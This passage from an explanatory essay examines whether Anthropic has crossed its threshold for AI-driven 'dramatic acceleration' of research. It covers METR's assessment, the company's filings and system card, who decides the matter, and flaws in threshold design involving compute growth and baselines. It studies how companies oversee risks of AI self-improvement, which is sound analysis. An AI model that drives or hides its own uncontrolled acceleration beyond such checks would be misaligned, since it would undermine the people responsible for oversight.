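Suppose that computing power stops growing, but AI makes algorithms improve ninefold instead of threefold. Effective compute then grows ninefold, as it did before. Without AI it would have grown only threefold, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale. AI has therefore doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would otherwise have been. Under the July version, Anthropic still would not consider the threshold crossed, because progress might then continue at the same rate instead of accelerating.

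In both clarifications, Anthropic chose the interpretation that is harder to meet. That doesn't show bad faith, since Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement and admits that this has been difficult to define. But a company that rewords a threshold while approaching it will find it hard to convince outsiders that it has clarified the threshold without raising it.

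### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In August 2026, Anthropic publicly put the acceleration below a factor of 2, but METR's figure of 1.97 from the private risk report is too uncertain to distinguish from 2.

Anthropic's position then changed within about a week, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public:

- **2 November.** In a filing for the share sale, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as quoted by Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. It had not found that any current model crossed it. It also acknowledged that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration promptly, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*.
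- **5 November.** METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that from her reading of the assessment and the policy, "it looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed", as quoted by thezvi.
- **9 November.** In the system card for Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, Anthropic wrote that it didn't consider this model to have met the threshold, but that the assessment was uncertain.
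- **10 November.** In an amended filing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

Zinner points out that the last two statements are compatible, because the first covers only Mythos 5.2, while the second also takes in models that Anthropic has yet to build.

It is less clear whether Anthropic has already observed a doubling. METR's estimate of 1.9 is close to 2, but Toby Ord attributes part of it to a one-off jump from Mythos's much larger training run, and his estimate after adjusting for that is only 1.4. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez calls this a fair point about the test scores. She also reports a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who says the scores aren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the only evidence Anthropic didn't redact. Readers can't check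 that reply without the redacted evidence.

Anthropic's policy requires double the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions. The earlier calculation from METR's central estimates gave only about 1.6 times that rate, but the shortfall is well within the uncertainty.

Cotra's conclusion is easier to defend if it rests mainly on the word "expect". METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next year, so Anthropic could reasonably expect a doubling even if it hadn't quite measured one. Anthropic gave the same kind of reason on 10 November.

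The difference between expecting a capability and observing it could affect Anthropic's obligations. The policy requires external review of a heavily redacted risk report when the report covers a *model* that crosses the threshold. If Anthropic has crossed the threshold only because of models it expects to build, this requirement may not apply to its current models.

Rodriguez reported that Anthropic had said only that it was evaluating the implications. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The threshold concerns the use of a model by the company's own researchers, which withholding it from customers doesn't by itself prevent.

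### Who makes the decision

Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The officer is Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who defended the redactions in METR's assessment, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Chan and Huamani write that he has promised a report on where the company stands against its policy. Both men know far more about Anthropic's research than any outsider, but a delay would hurt the company that employs them.

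*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes a similar complaint about OpenAI, noting that outside organisations helped to test GPT-5.5 for biological and cybersecurity risks, but none tested it for self-improvement. The essay argues that independent bodies should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can at least investigate the question, although Anthropic chose how much of the evidence to make public.

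### Late warnings and shifting baselines

A threshold based on replacing workers is relatively easy to understand and doesn't depend on how fast the field was moving in some earlier year, but it can trigger too late. If AI could do 90% of a research staff's work in almost no time but none of the other 10%, it couldn't replace the staff, yet the pace of progress could easily double.

Lowering the threshold to the level of an entry-level researcher helps only partly. Because AI's abilities are uneven, a model might transform research while failing at something every new employee can do, such as keeping track of a colleague's changing priorities. Or it might do everything a new employee does but make little difference, because the company already had enough entry-level labour.

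A progress-based threshold avoids this problem by measuring what the policies are most concerned about. It doesn't matter whether AI replaces researchers, assists them or works in some way that nobody predicted. The disadvantage is that progress also depends on computing power. In Anthropic's example, where effective compute has to grow 81-fold instead of ninefold, the required improvement in algorithms depends on how fast computing power grows:

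| Growth in computing power | Required growth in algorithmic efficiency | Pace of algorithmic progress, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81-fold | 4 times |
| 3-fold (as before) | 27-fold | 3 times |
| 9-fold | 9-fold | 2 times |
| 27-fold | 3-fold | Unchanged |

In the last row, computing power accounts for the whole doubling, so Anthropic would not count that doubling. Between the extremes, the same help from AI could be enough to cross the threshold in a year when the company buys many chips but not when it buys few.

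Whether a company crosses a threshold also depends on the earlier period used for comparison. Suppose its models improved by 8 points a year on some index from 2020 to 2024, by 12 in 2025 and by 20 in 2026 (invented figures). The 2026 pace is 2.5 times that of 2020 to 2024 but only 1.7 times that of 2025, so the company crosses a threshold of 2 only if it uses the first comparison. Anthropic's rule of using the fastest earlier period prevents a company from crossing the threshold just because it chose a slow one. That period must also be free of significant AI contributions, so as those contributions grow, the most recent period that qualifies gets older and less like the present.

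Measuring progress also takes time, and a faster company makes more progress before it gets the result. If OpenAI were progressing at five times the 2024 pace and measured this for three months, it would make 15 months' worth of progress before it could confirm that it had reached the Critical level.

Anthropic suggests that adding thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, with less demanding precautions, may be sensible. One candidate is the share of research that Claude leads. The company could have set a limit on that share in February, when it was still below 1%.
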